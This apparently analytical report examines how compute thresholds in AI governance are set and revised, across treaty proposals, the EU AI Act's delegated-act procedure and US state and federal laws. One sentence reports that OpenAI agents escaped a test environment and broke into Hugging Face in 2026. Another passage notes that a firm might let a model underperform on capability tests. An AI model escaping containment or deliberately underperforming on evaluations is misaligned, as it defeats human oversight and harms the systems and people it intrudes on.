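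A published red-team exercise looked for ways the plan could fail in China. It didn't examine how thresholds would be updated, but several of its findings affect the evidence that an updating body would use. The plan relies on regulators independent of politics, which the red-team considered unrealistic in a one-party state. Local officials might also protect a laboratory that brought growth and prestige to their region. In the air pollution campaign that began in 2013, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until Beijing sent its own inspectors.

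The red-team also described how a laboratory could train several models below the threshold and merge them into a much stronger one without being noticed by regulators who relied on its paperwork. A body that tracked progress through such paperwork would lower the threshold too late. The red-team recommended giving up on independence and aiming for competence and verification, as in China's civil nuclear sector, where international inspectors work alongside state agencies. It also warned that the United States and its leading laboratories might be a larger obstacle than China.

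### Safety institutes as the revising body

ControlAI has also proposed turning AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, into independent national regulators. These regulators would apply compute thresholds together with benchmarks of general intelligence. Scholefield and colleagues would give the institutes an international role in their proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty.

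The proposed treaty would require the institutes to audit models above a compute threshold during development. The institutes would set and revise the threshold, decide how to calculate it, and add other measures if compute proved inadequate. This mandate is broader than in most proposals, but the treaty doesn't specify a starting figure, timetable or voting rule.

Crossing the threshold would bring scrutiny, but a ban would depend on a judgement about the particular model. The proposal has two different defaults for cases where the institutes disagree. In one sentence, the institutes should "be convinced" that a model poses no unacceptable risk, so a model they disagreed about would presumably have to wait. In the next, states pause development if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, so the same model could go ahead. Disagreement might be the normal case, since Scholefield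 and colleagues accept that nobody can yet test a model well enough to certify it as safe.

The institutes would also have different evidence. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models developed in its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. At the time, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work. Without a voting rule, an American institute and its Chinese counterpart could each clear its own country's models and block the other's.

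### Pausing by minority vote

A 2026 proposal would place most advanced computing power in a few remote sites under an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR). Nobody could do AI research above a compute threshold outside the sites it supervised. The threshold would fall as algorithms improved, which would enlarge the organisation's monopoly and create the same conflict of interest as under MAGIC. The proposal doesn't specify a figure for the threshold, who would lower it or by what vote.

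It does have voting rules for stopping dangerous work. A large enough minority of states could impose a pause against the organisation's wishes. A minority could also switch off chips remotely, for example about 30% of members, or six states in an organisation of 20, though the proposal leaves open a share above half. This is meant to prevent any coalition from shielding a dangerous project without letting a handful of states abuse the switch.

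This is the reverse of MIRI's November agreement, under which either of two countries can block a cut. The proposal would make a pause much easier to get, but the United States and China would have to let a group of smaller states turn off their data centres. Under the proposal, France, Britain, the EU and other willing states would first form a coalition and put pressure on the rest, which might take too long given how fast AI is developing.

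Aguirre's *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), leaves the decision to individual governments. Countries that host AI systems would ban any model whose outputs took more than 10^27 FLOP of total compute, a thousand times MIRI's cap. They would also ban systems that run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of 320,000 A100s. The speed limit covers some computation that a training threshold misses. Both limits are "adjustable as appropriate", but the chapter describes no procedure for adjusting them.

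| Proposal | Line | Who would revise it | Voting rule for revision | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's draft treaty | Ban above 10^24 FLOP, duties above 10^21 | Yearly conference, later an agency | None | Down, unless the agency lifts the ban |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a threshold with no number | AI safety institutes | None | Open |
| IOCCR | Monopoly above a threshold with no number | Not settled | None; a minority can impose a pause | Down |
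| Aguirre | Ban above 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP per second | Host governments | None | Open, though better algorithms may force it down |

### A schedule written in advance

A treaty could avoid many of these gaps by setting future changes when states sign it. One proposal has two thresholds that rise slightly every day on a published schedule. Inspectors must oversee training runs above the lower one, the Frontier threshold, and runs above the higher one, the Horizon threshold, are illegal by default. The daily rise is meant to avoid the sudden jump in capabilities that could follow if governments ended a long pause all at once.

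The proposal doesn't fix the rate. At 0.1% a day, the thresholds would rise 44% a year, and a developer that wanted to train at twice today's limit would know it could start in 693 days. A run that was lawful when it began would never become illegal before it finished. Lobbyists would also have less to influence, because the thresholds would rise without anyone's approval. They would instead focus on the negotiations that set the starting thresholds and the rate, and on any later attempt to reopen them.

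The counting rules would be another target for revision. This proposal counts all computation behind a model back to September 2021, including the training of earlier models that produced its data, which would close the loophole that distillation creates in ordinary thresholds. It also weights each operation by its precision, so a 16-bit multiplication counts as 1.2 standard FLOP and a 32-bit one as 1.3. Changing these precision weights would change how much computation is allowed, even if the threshold stayed the same.

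The schedule only raises the thresholds. If a discovery makes compute more powerful, a neutral international board of experts has to vote to lower them, through a process that is supposed to be both very fast and legally formal. The proposal therefore still needs a technical body for the harder decisions. If algorithms improved tenfold a year and the board did nothing, the effective compute permitted would grow about 14-fold each year under a limit that rose by 44% annually, and tenfold under a frozen limit.

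A treaty could also schedule its cap to fall by a fixed factor every year, chosen to match the expected rate of algorithmic progress. The cuts would then continue during a deadlock, and a state that wanted a weaker ban would have to win a vote to stop them. This would remove the main weakness of MIRI's consensus rule, but only if the drafters guessed the rate correctly. The table gives the error after three years if they guessed wrong.

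| Yearly cut written into the treaty | Actual progress 3× a year | Actual progress 6× a year | Actual progress 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 times too loose | 216 times too loose | 1,000 times too loose |
| 3× | On target | 8 times too loose | 37 times too loose |
| 6× | 8 times too strict | On target | 4.6 times too loose |
| 10× | 37 times too strict | 4.6 times too strict | On target |

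Even a poor guess is much better than no revision if progress is fast. But the rate is uncertain, and the treaty might lower it. If it fell to Epoch AI's 2.23× a year for smaller runs, a treaty that assumed 10× a year would be about 90 times too strict after three years. States would have good reason to abandon the schedule, and perhaps the treaty with it. A falling cap also makes long runs harder to plan, because a run could begin under the cap and finish over it. The treaty would have to state which day's cap applies.

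A schedule seems most useful as the default when a technical body can't agree. The body could then correct the rate as evidence came in, and a state could no longer weaken the ban just by blocking votes.

### Linking the line to the largest training run

A formula can tie a threshold to a measurement instead of a date. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, studied thresholds that cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. They projected the growth of total AI compute, estimated the share that would go to training released models, and divided that share among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023.

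They forecast that a fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the last. The relative threshold would cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year in the median forecast, with a range of 6 to 35. A regulator could plan its staffing around that count, and the threshold would adjust without a vote.

However, one company can move such a threshold. If it trained a model ten times larger than any before, the threshold would also rise tenfold, and rivals just below the old frontier could immediately fall outside the rules. The formula also does not work as a ban. If nobody may train above a tenth of the largest run so far, no lawful run can set a new record, so the threshold stays fixed while algorithms improve.

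### Linking the line to efficiency or test results

For a ban, the more relevant measurement is how much compute a given ability takes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" whose threshold an expert panel would regularly revise. The panel could adjust the threshold when a model reached a set level on broad capability tests with less compute than any earlier model had needed.

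This could become a formula. If the least compute used to train a model to some reference level of ability was *F*₀ FLOP when the treaty began and is *F* now, a cap of *C* would become *C* × *F* ÷ *F*₀. For example, if *F*₀ was 4 × 10^23 and a developer later reached the same level with 10^23 FLOP, a cap of 10^24 would fall to 2.5 × 10^23. The reference level has to be one that lawful models can reach, or nobody could measure *F*.

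Ho and colleagues used a similar method to check their sixfold estimate, looking for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. But their estimate is far too uncertain to use for automatically deciding what is a crime. The formula would also reward secrecy, because a company that published an efficient model would tighten the cap on itself and everyone else. It might therefore keep the method quiet or let the model underperform on the tests.

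Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open which tests to use and want a large safety margin until testing improves. They keep compute as the main limit because tests for known dangers can't rule out unknown ones. They think broad tests are still good enough to calibrate the compute limit, which is a more modest task.

*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a plan posted online, would have a regulator raise the maximum size of a training run every 1 January. The regulator would evaluate all models submitted by 30 June as one group and, on 31 December, approve those that pass. If none passes, the next increase would wait until one does. Companies would gain nothing by finishing before the June deadline, so they would have less reason to rush. According to the plan, a regular timetable also makes it less likely that a temporary pause becomes permanent.

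The plan depends on tests designed around one generation of models still working on the next, and on most progress coming from compute. A commenter objected that a sudden algorithmic advance would break the plan. The author conceded that it doesn't directly regulate algorithms. He trusted a regulator to measure compute and run tests chosen beforehand, but not to recognise an important new algorithm, because algorithms, unlike compute, have no natural scale. Another reader expected the regulator to halt all increases indefinitely as models approached superintelligence, because every model would by then be at least somewhat dangerous.

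Small models are a bigger gap in the plan, which lets developers train models two or three generations behind the frontier without oversight. If a generation lasts a year and algorithms improve tenfold annually, a training run of a size approved two years earlier could match one that would have needed 100 times as much compute when that size was approved.

A 2026 proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, would base thresholds on how far AI companies had automated particular kinds of AI research, rather than on compute or dates. Crossing a threshold would bring incentives to move people and compute into safety research or into the wider use of existing AI. These incentives are much weaker than a ban, but the thresholds track the development most likely to upset a fixed schedule, since automated research could change the rate of algorithmic progress.

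### Objections to the number itself

Some critics think compute thresholds are flawed no matter how they are revised. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, asked in 2024 whether regulation should depend on a model's cost and computation or on a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that thresholds are a sensible first step for choosing which models to examine, and that rules without them would burden start-ups. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends them as imperfect but among the best tools available. These arguments support using thresholds to trigger regulation, but they are weaker support for using them to define a ban, because a ban leaves no model to examine.

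The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that rules based on a model's training compute may quickly go out of date, because more of a system's abilities now come from the software around the model and the computing power used to run it. It proposed regulating companies instead, which would help a government decide whom to supervise. But a treaty that bans training would still have to define which training runs are illegal.

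*Beyond the threshold*, a 2026 critique, identifies failures that raising or lowering a compute threshold can't fix. The first is that developers can replace compute with better algorithms, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model. Lawyers at the Institute for Law & AI call the general problem governance misspecification, in which a rule relies on a proxy that stops tracking what the rule was meant to control. A body that can change only the threshold's value can't solve this problem. It would need the power to change what the treaty measures, which the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would give the safety institutes. States would then be agreeing to limits whose basic terms might change.

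Aguirre accepts that compute caps will become harder to maintain and may one day be largely irrelevant. He also expects complaints about surveillance, and answers that monitoring would involve a few large companies and could collect usage data without access to their models. He still thinks the caps are worth having because they would allow time to build better controls.

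## The European Union's power to change its compute threshold

The EU's AI Act includes a kind of revision procedure that most treaty proposals lack. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change the Act's compute threshold without new legislation, unless the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments vote, objects within a few months. The Commission has not used this power since the Act entered into force in August 2024. Meanwhile, Parliament and the Council passed a new ban through the full legislative process in about a year.

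### What crossing 10^25 FLOP means

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, by considering other criteria such as the model's benchmark results and the number of businesses that use it.

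The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A model can therefore stop meeting the definition when newer models overtake it, even if its own capabilities have not changed. The European Commission likewise explains in its published answers about the Act that updates should keep the threshold singling out the most advanced models.

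Article 51(3) lists algorithmic improvements and better hardware as reasons to change the threshold but does not specify whether to raise or lower it. If the aim were to keep covering the capabilities that 10^25 FLOP produced in late 2023, when legislators settled on the number, Epoch AI's estimate of a tenfold yearly fall in the compute required would put the threshold near 10^22 today. If the aim is to cover the most advanced models, fivefold yearly growth in the largest training runs would put it a little above 10^27. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities favours the higher figure, and the Commission can't change that definition by itself.

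A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Notice is required this early because developers allocate their compute well before training starts, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The provider must then test the model, including by attacking it as a malicious user would, and protect it against theft and hacking. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

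A provider can contest the presumption when it notifies the Commission, by arguing that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on this, and Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the argument must be based on the model's capabilities. The Commission decides whether the evidence is sufficient, and the Act does not suspend the provider's duties in the meantime.

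The word "exceptionally" made sense when GPT-4 was almost the only model above the threshold, but it fits badly now. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP used about a twenty-fifth as much compute as the largest training runs of 2025, so its provider could plausibly argue that it no longer matches the most advanced models. If dozens of providers can make this argument, the Commission must either judge each case individually or raise the threshold.

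### From a draft to a new number

The Commission can change the threshold by adopting a delegated act, which changes non-essential parts of a law under a power granted by that law. Article 97 of the AI Act sets out the procedure. Staff of the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, would write the draft. The Commission must then consult experts appointed by each member state, and it usually publishes a draft for four weeks of public comment. These steps have no deadline.

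Once the commissioners adopt the act, they send it to Parliament and the Council on the same day. Each has three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. The act takes effect if neither objects in that time, or sooner if both confirm that they won't. An act adopted on 1 March would take effect around 1 June, or around 1 September after an extension. At the growth rates above, the threshold would fall out of date by a factor of about two or three in those six months, which is tolerable for a regulatory trigger.

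Parliament and the Council can stop a delegated act but can't amend it. Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, 361 of 720, so absences and abstentions help the Commission. The Council needs a qualified majority, which requires a broad coalition of governments representing most of the EU's population. France and Germany could not block or force a change by themselves. A government that does nothing before the deadline has accepted the number in the act, whereas MIRI's November agreement has no clear rule on silence.

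The Council has used its right to object. In February 2019 the Commission adopted a list of 23 countries and territories with weak controls on money laundering, including Saudi Arabia and four American territories. The Saudi and American governments protested, and three weeks later the Council rejected the list unanimously. An AI threshold that affected American companies could provoke similar pressure.

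Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, by the same majorities. Acts already in force would remain valid, so the last threshold would apply until legislators set a new one. The power runs for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on its use nine months before that period ends, around November 2028. The power then renews for another five years unless Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before it expires.

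| | The 10^25 threshold | The list of banned practices |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change? | The Commission | The Commission, though Parliament and the Council can add to its bill |
| Who decides on it? | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Parliament and the Council together |
| How long does it take? | Three to six months after adoption, with no limit on drafting | About a year for the 2026 ban |
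| What if they fail to agree? | The old number applies | The old list applies |
| Can a state opt out? | No | No |

Under Article 51(3), the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts "when necessary" for the thresholds to reflect the state of the art. Pinsent Masons calls this a statutory duty, and EU courts have enforced such duties before. A law on biocides required the Commission to adopt scientific criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the deadline while studying the economic effects, Sweden sued, and in 2015 the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law.

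However, Sweden's case depended on a deadline, and Article 51(3) doesn't set one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that where a law sets no deadline, the Commission may choose when to adopt secondary legislation. When legislators amended the AI Act in 2026, they gave the Commission until 2 August 2027 to adopt delegated acts on the overlap between the rules for high-risk AI and those for ordinary products, but they set no deadline for the compute threshold.

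### The scientific panel and its limits

The Act also sets up a body that resembles the technical body in the treaty proposals. Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* describes a group of up to 60 people who serve renewable two-year terms, with at least one from every member state and no more than three from any country. Members may not work for or have a contract with an AI provider while they serve, and their declarations of interest are public, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*.

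The panel can advise on how to classify models, but it has no formal role in changing the threshold. Article 97 requires the Commission to consult the member states' experts and doesn't mention the panel. The Commission appoints the panel's members, whose task under Article 68 is to "advise and support" the AI Office.

The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. After an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act, and the Commission may designate the model even if its training took far less than 10^25 FLOP. This is like lowering the threshold for a single model. If a company used 10^24 FLOP to distil a large model into a small one that was nearly as capable, lowering the threshold enough to cover the small model would also cover hundreds of harmless ones. An alert would cover only that model. But the panel must first know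 about the model, and the provider has no duty to notify anyone.

The Commission did not appoint the scientific panel until June 2026, ten months after the duties for these models began to apply and almost a year after governments had started to argue about the threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists what members discussed on 23 November 2026, including evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. The list does not include the threshold, though the Commission invited members to suggest topics.

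### Why the bans need new legislation

Article 5 of the Act bans certain uses of AI, such as social scoring and systems that manipulate people into harming themselves. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide turnover, more than twice the maximum for a provider that ignores its duties on systemic risk. The Commission must consider once a year whether the list of banned uses needs changing. Article 5 gives it no power to adopt delegated acts, so it can only report its findings to Parliament and the Council.

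The same yearly review covers the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, and the Commission may amend that list by delegated act. Legislators let the Commission decide which systems carry duties, within criteria they had set, but deliberately kept for themselves the decision about which systems to ban from sale.

The European Union has since added to its AI bans once. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the *Digital Omnibus on AI*, prohibits "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

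The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025 to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. Parliament and the Council added the ban to the bill during their negotiations. The final text is dated 8 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July. The ban applied from 2 December, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). That was 378 days after the Commission proposed the bill, and the ban took less time because it was added later.

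That is fast for the EU. The original list of bans took nearly four years, from April 2021 to February 2025. The nudification ban had the advantage of being added to a bill that was already in progress and had to pass before August 2026, when the high-risk rules would otherwise have applied. The Omnibus also skipped the usual impact assessment and consultation, as a lawyer quoted in Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* pointed out. A change to a prohibited training threshold might not have a similar bill to join, and would probably face much more opposition than a ban on fake nude images.

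Part of the ban also updates without a vote. A general image generator is illegal if it can foreseeably produce this material and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the recitals, the explanatory part of the law, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so providers must do more as filtering methods improve. However, a company can't look up in advance exactly which safeguards are enough. A training ban written this way, such as one on models that developers cannot show to be safe, would never go out of date, but developers could not be sure whether they were committing a crime.

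### Could the Commission move a prohibition line?

If the EU banned AI training above some amount of compute, legislators could let the Commission change that amount only if it were a "non-essential" element of the law under Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The law itself would have to define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the Commission's power, and Parliament and the Council would have to be able to revoke the power or object to its use.

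The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, explained what counts as essential in 2012, when it annulled rules on how border guards could stop and search ships at sea. The Council had adopted those rules without a full legislative procedure. The Court held that such rules involve political choices between conflicting interests, and that the legislature must grant powers to interfere with people's fundamental rights on this scale. A training ban would restrict the freedom to do business and the freedom of research, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects, so the decision to have one is surely essential.

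The number is different, because the Commission already extends bans by delegated act in other fields. EU law restricts hazardous substances in electronic equipment, and in 2015 the Commission added four plastic softeners to the list, with a maximum of 0.1% by weight. Drug law is a closer parallel. Legislators have defined drug trafficking as a crime, and since 2018 the Commission has added new synthetic drugs to the definition by delegated act, after the EU's drugs agency assesses the risks of each one. Member states must then make dealing in the drug a crime. The Commission also uses delegated acts to update the EU's list of goods that need an export licence.

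So letting the Commission move a prohibition threshold seems lawful if the legislation itself bans training above it, states its purpose, and specifies when to move it, for example when developers can reach a named level of ability with less compute. The legislation might also limit how far each delegated act could move the threshold. A power to set the threshold wherever the Commission thought best would be much easier to challenge, since a tenfold cut could close down a whole line of business. The formulas and schedules in the previous section would help because they leave the Commission fewer political choices.

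The usual procedure would still be too slow for a ban. Some EU laws have an urgency procedure, under which a delegated act applies at once and stays in force unless Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act's Article 97 has none, but a law that banned training could include one. An emergency cut to the threshold would then stay in force by default, whereas in MIRI's drafts it lapses after thirty days unless the drafts' own council approves it.

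Giving the decision to the experts themselves would be harder because of *Meroni*, a 1958 case. The High Authority, the forerunner of the Commission, had left two private bodies to run a scheme to even out the price of scrap metal, and an Italian steel company contested the amount it was charged. The Court held that the High Authority could delegate only clearly defined executive powers that courts can review against objective criteria, not discretion wide enough to amount to making economic policy.

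The Court relaxed this somewhat in 2014. EU legislators had given an agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the power to ban short selling in an emergency. (Short sellers sell borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back more cheaply.) Britain sued, but the judges upheld the power because the law limited it. ESMA could act only if national authorities had not dealt with a threat to financial stability that had cross-border effects. It first had to consult the EU's board for systemic financial risk, and each ban expired after three months unless ESMA renewed it.

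An EU agency could probably hold a similar power over training runs. If tests showed a sudden danger, it could halt runs above a lower limit for a few months, under conditions written into the law. That would be close to the emergency power of MIRI's Director-General. A lasting power to choose the cap would be doubtful, because the cap determines which companies may build advanced AI, a decision that is hard to call purely technical. The AI Office avoids this problem because it is part of the Commission, but the scientific panel would face it if legislators made its advice binding.

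### How the number stayed at 10^25

Complaints about the threshold began before it applied to anyone. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) reported in February that more efficient training, distillation and reinforcement learning (training by reward) were undermining compute as a measure of risk. On this view, the threshold would miss capable models trained with relatively little compute.

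By July the more prominent complaint, made by France and Germany, was that the threshold covered too many models. Bertuzzi reported that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision but wanted to combine it with a rebuttal mechanism. The Act already lets providers contest the presumption, so the experts presumably wanted a more usable mechanism. The Commission planned to brief member states on its intentions on 18 September 2025, at a meeting of the European AI Board, where governments coordinate their work on the Act.

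The Commission preferred to keep the threshold out of its wider simplification of digital rules, possibly for tactical reasons. Parliament and the Council can rewrite any part of a bill, so reopening Article 51 in one would have invited them to bargain over the whole system for advanced models. With a delegated act, they could only accept or reject the Commission's number.

In October 2025, the Commission's research arm, the Joint Research Centre, published six reports on regulating general-purpose models. According to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025), their subjects included the training compute threshold, how to identify high-impact capabilities, and whether a model's reach should count towards systemic risk. By then the Commission had the legal power to change the threshold, and two large member states were asking it to act.

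The Omnibus proposal a month later did not change the threshold. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delays in the proposal but complained that it "misses critical opportunities to raise the outdated compute threshold". The complaint was weak in one respect, because the Commission could raise the threshold without the Omnibus.

In early February 2026 an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities for the Act, after rules of procedure for enforcement, LexisNexis reported. The note gave lower priority to work on the broader criteria for systemic risk, and it was unclear whether the Commission would drop that work for the year. If it did, it would still review the threshold, which could give firms relief, but would set aside work that might catch capable models below the threshold.

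By April the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, and Bertuzzi described the issue as an early test of whether the Act could keep up with the market. The final Omnibus of July 2026 did not change the threshold, and the 2023 figure was still in place when the Commission's enforcement powers began in August.

Little suggests that the threshold will change soon. As of early December 2026 it is still 10^25 FLOP, about sixteen months after the Commission's plan to update it became public. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the AI Board's meeting on 18 November 2026, and the summary covers industrial policy, AI literacy and banned practices, but not the threshold.

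### How many models, and for whom

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) also gives a count of over 30, citing Epoch AI's data of May 2026, but that may repeat the older figure. The true number is probably higher, because many companies don't publish their training compute. If the threshold stays fixed, 103 to 306 models could exceed it by the end of 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's forecast.

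This matters to the regulator as well as to companies. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If the unit had 40 staff, that forecast would mean about three to eight models per employee, most of them well behind the frontier. A higher threshold would let the unit concentrate on the most capable models. This is the best argument for raising the threshold, and it does not depend on companies' profits.

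Everyone on record in these reports, from the French government to Bengio, wanted the threshold revised, but the Commission did not revise it, so the lobbying did not simply capture the regulator. Companies may still have got some relief through weak enforcement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* investigation that found fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and shortages of staff and money had hampered enforcement. A threshold that is too low burdens a company little if nobody checks whether it meets its obligations. Weak enforcement is worse than a higher threshold, because it also relieves the developers of the most dangerous models and no parliament gets a chance to object.

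The delay has at least kept the threshold predictable, so a developer that planned a training run in 2024 could rely on the same number in 2026. Raising it would not have hurt that predictability much, since removing a duty does not put any company in breach of the law. Lowering it would be harder on developers because some models they had already released would carry new duties, so a delegated act that lowered it would need a transition period.

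The threshold is more predictable than the Commission's decisions about individual models, because a provider can't easily tell whether the Commission will accept its rebuttal or designate a model below the threshold. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a flexible but uncertain legal category instead of resolving what it means. On that view, the threshold is a precise number for a concept the law has left vague, and updating the number would not clarify the concept.

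Raising the threshold has also become more politically awkward. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the Commission has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about such incidents. In November civil society organisations urged EU leaders to enforce the Act fully and to build the capacity to check providers' compute declarations. A threshold of 10^26 would almost certainly still cover both companies' strongest models, but the Commission would have to explain why it was relaxing a safety rule a few months after the first serious loss-of-control incidents. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, so the Commission can delay the decision indefinitely.

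## Compute thresholds in United States law

American governments have set or proposed compute thresholds since October 2023, all of them regulatory triggers and almost all at 10^26 FLOP. The proposals differ mainly in who may change the number, from one cabinet secretary to both houses of Congress and the President. Nobody has changed it yet. If the compute needed for a given ability has fallen tenfold a year since October 2023, about 10^23 FLOP would now be enough for an ability that took 10^26 then.

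### A number that one official could change

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the Commerce Department when they trained very large models. After consulting four other senior officials, the Commerce Secretary had to define which models and computer clusters the requirement covered, and update that definition "as needed on a regular basis". Until the Secretary set a definition, a provisional threshold of 10^26 operations applied, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA.

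This was the loosest delegation in any American measure, because the Secretary could have raised or lowered the numbers without a vote. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept 10^26 for models and adjusted only the definition of a reportable cluster. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025.

Congress had never voted on the threshold. The president created the reporting duty by an order under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial mobilisation, so his successor could revoke it without Congress, and did so less than fifteen months later.

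### California's move from regulator to adviser

*SB 1047*, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024, would have created a body closer to the technical bodies in the treaty proposals, called the Board of Frontier Models. The bill would have required the state's Government Operations Agency to issue regulations updating the definition of a "covered model" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, subject to the board's approval. The board would have had nine members, with seats for the AI industry, the open-source community, and experts in safety and weapons. If the agency did nothing, the old definition would have stayed in force.

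A separate cost test limited the agency's power to change which models were covered. According to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a model was covered only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. The agency could change the compute threshold but not the cost threshold, which rose only with inflation, as the law firm blog Inside Global Tech points out. MIRI's estimate that a run of 10^24 FLOP cost about a million dollars in 2025 implies that 10^26 cost about $100 million. Lowering the compute threshold would therefore have covered no additional models, because any smaller run would have failed the cost test. As chips got cheaper, the cost test would also have excluded more runs above 10^26, which the agency could not have prevented.

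Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He doubted that size and cost were the right things to regulate, but he called adaptability critical, so the veto was hardly a rejection of updating. Its successor, SB 53, provides for less updating. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature received the bill on 7 January 2025 and it became law on 29 September. The threshold is again 10^26, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million.

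Under SB 53, the California Department of Technology recommends to the legislature each year "whether and how to update" the definitions, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. According to the California Assembly analysis, an earlier version of the bill let the state's Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation, but the sponsors removed this power after opposition. Each draft since early 2024 had weakened the expert role. The California Assembly analysis of SB 1047 describes a specialist Frontier Model Division that would update the definition itself. The final SB 1047 moved that job to a general agency under a board, and SB 53 gives experts only an advisory role.

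The department must base its advice on developments in technology, scientific literature and accepted standards, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. It must also consider whether developers can tell before training starts that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These criteria promote legal certainty and favour compute over test results, which are not available until the model exists.

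If the department recommends a new threshold on 1 January 2027, a legislator must introduce a bill to adopt it, both houses must pass the bill by September, and the governor must sign it. An ordinary California statute would then take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency statute can take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in each house. A year's delay is tolerable for a trigger, and SB 53 went from introduction to signature in 265 days, though not every bill moves that fast.

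New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. New York's RAISE Act, like California's law, starts from a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. An office inside the state's financial regulator will oversee the act and can write rules, but it would need specific authority to change the threshold, because a general power to write rules doesn't let an agency replace a number in a statute. Illinois's SB 315 follows the same broad model and adds the independent audits described earlier.

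The three states' thresholds could diverge. If California raised its threshold to 10^27, a developer training at 5 × 10^26 would still have duties in New York, so the change would bring little relief until the other states copied it. California's advisers will therefore have influence beyond their formal role. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, likewise expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

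### Bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 operations to a Department of Energy testing programme, and would bar them from releasing a model without taking part. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* explains that the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but that it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

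A joint resolution must pass both houses and go to the President, like a law. The Secretary can therefore do little more than propose a change, which Congress is free to ignore. The bill would also have the department send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. According to the text on congress.wiki, the plan would recommend standards and licensing rules based on the test results. Congress would then have good evidence about where the threshold belonged, but would still make the decision itself.

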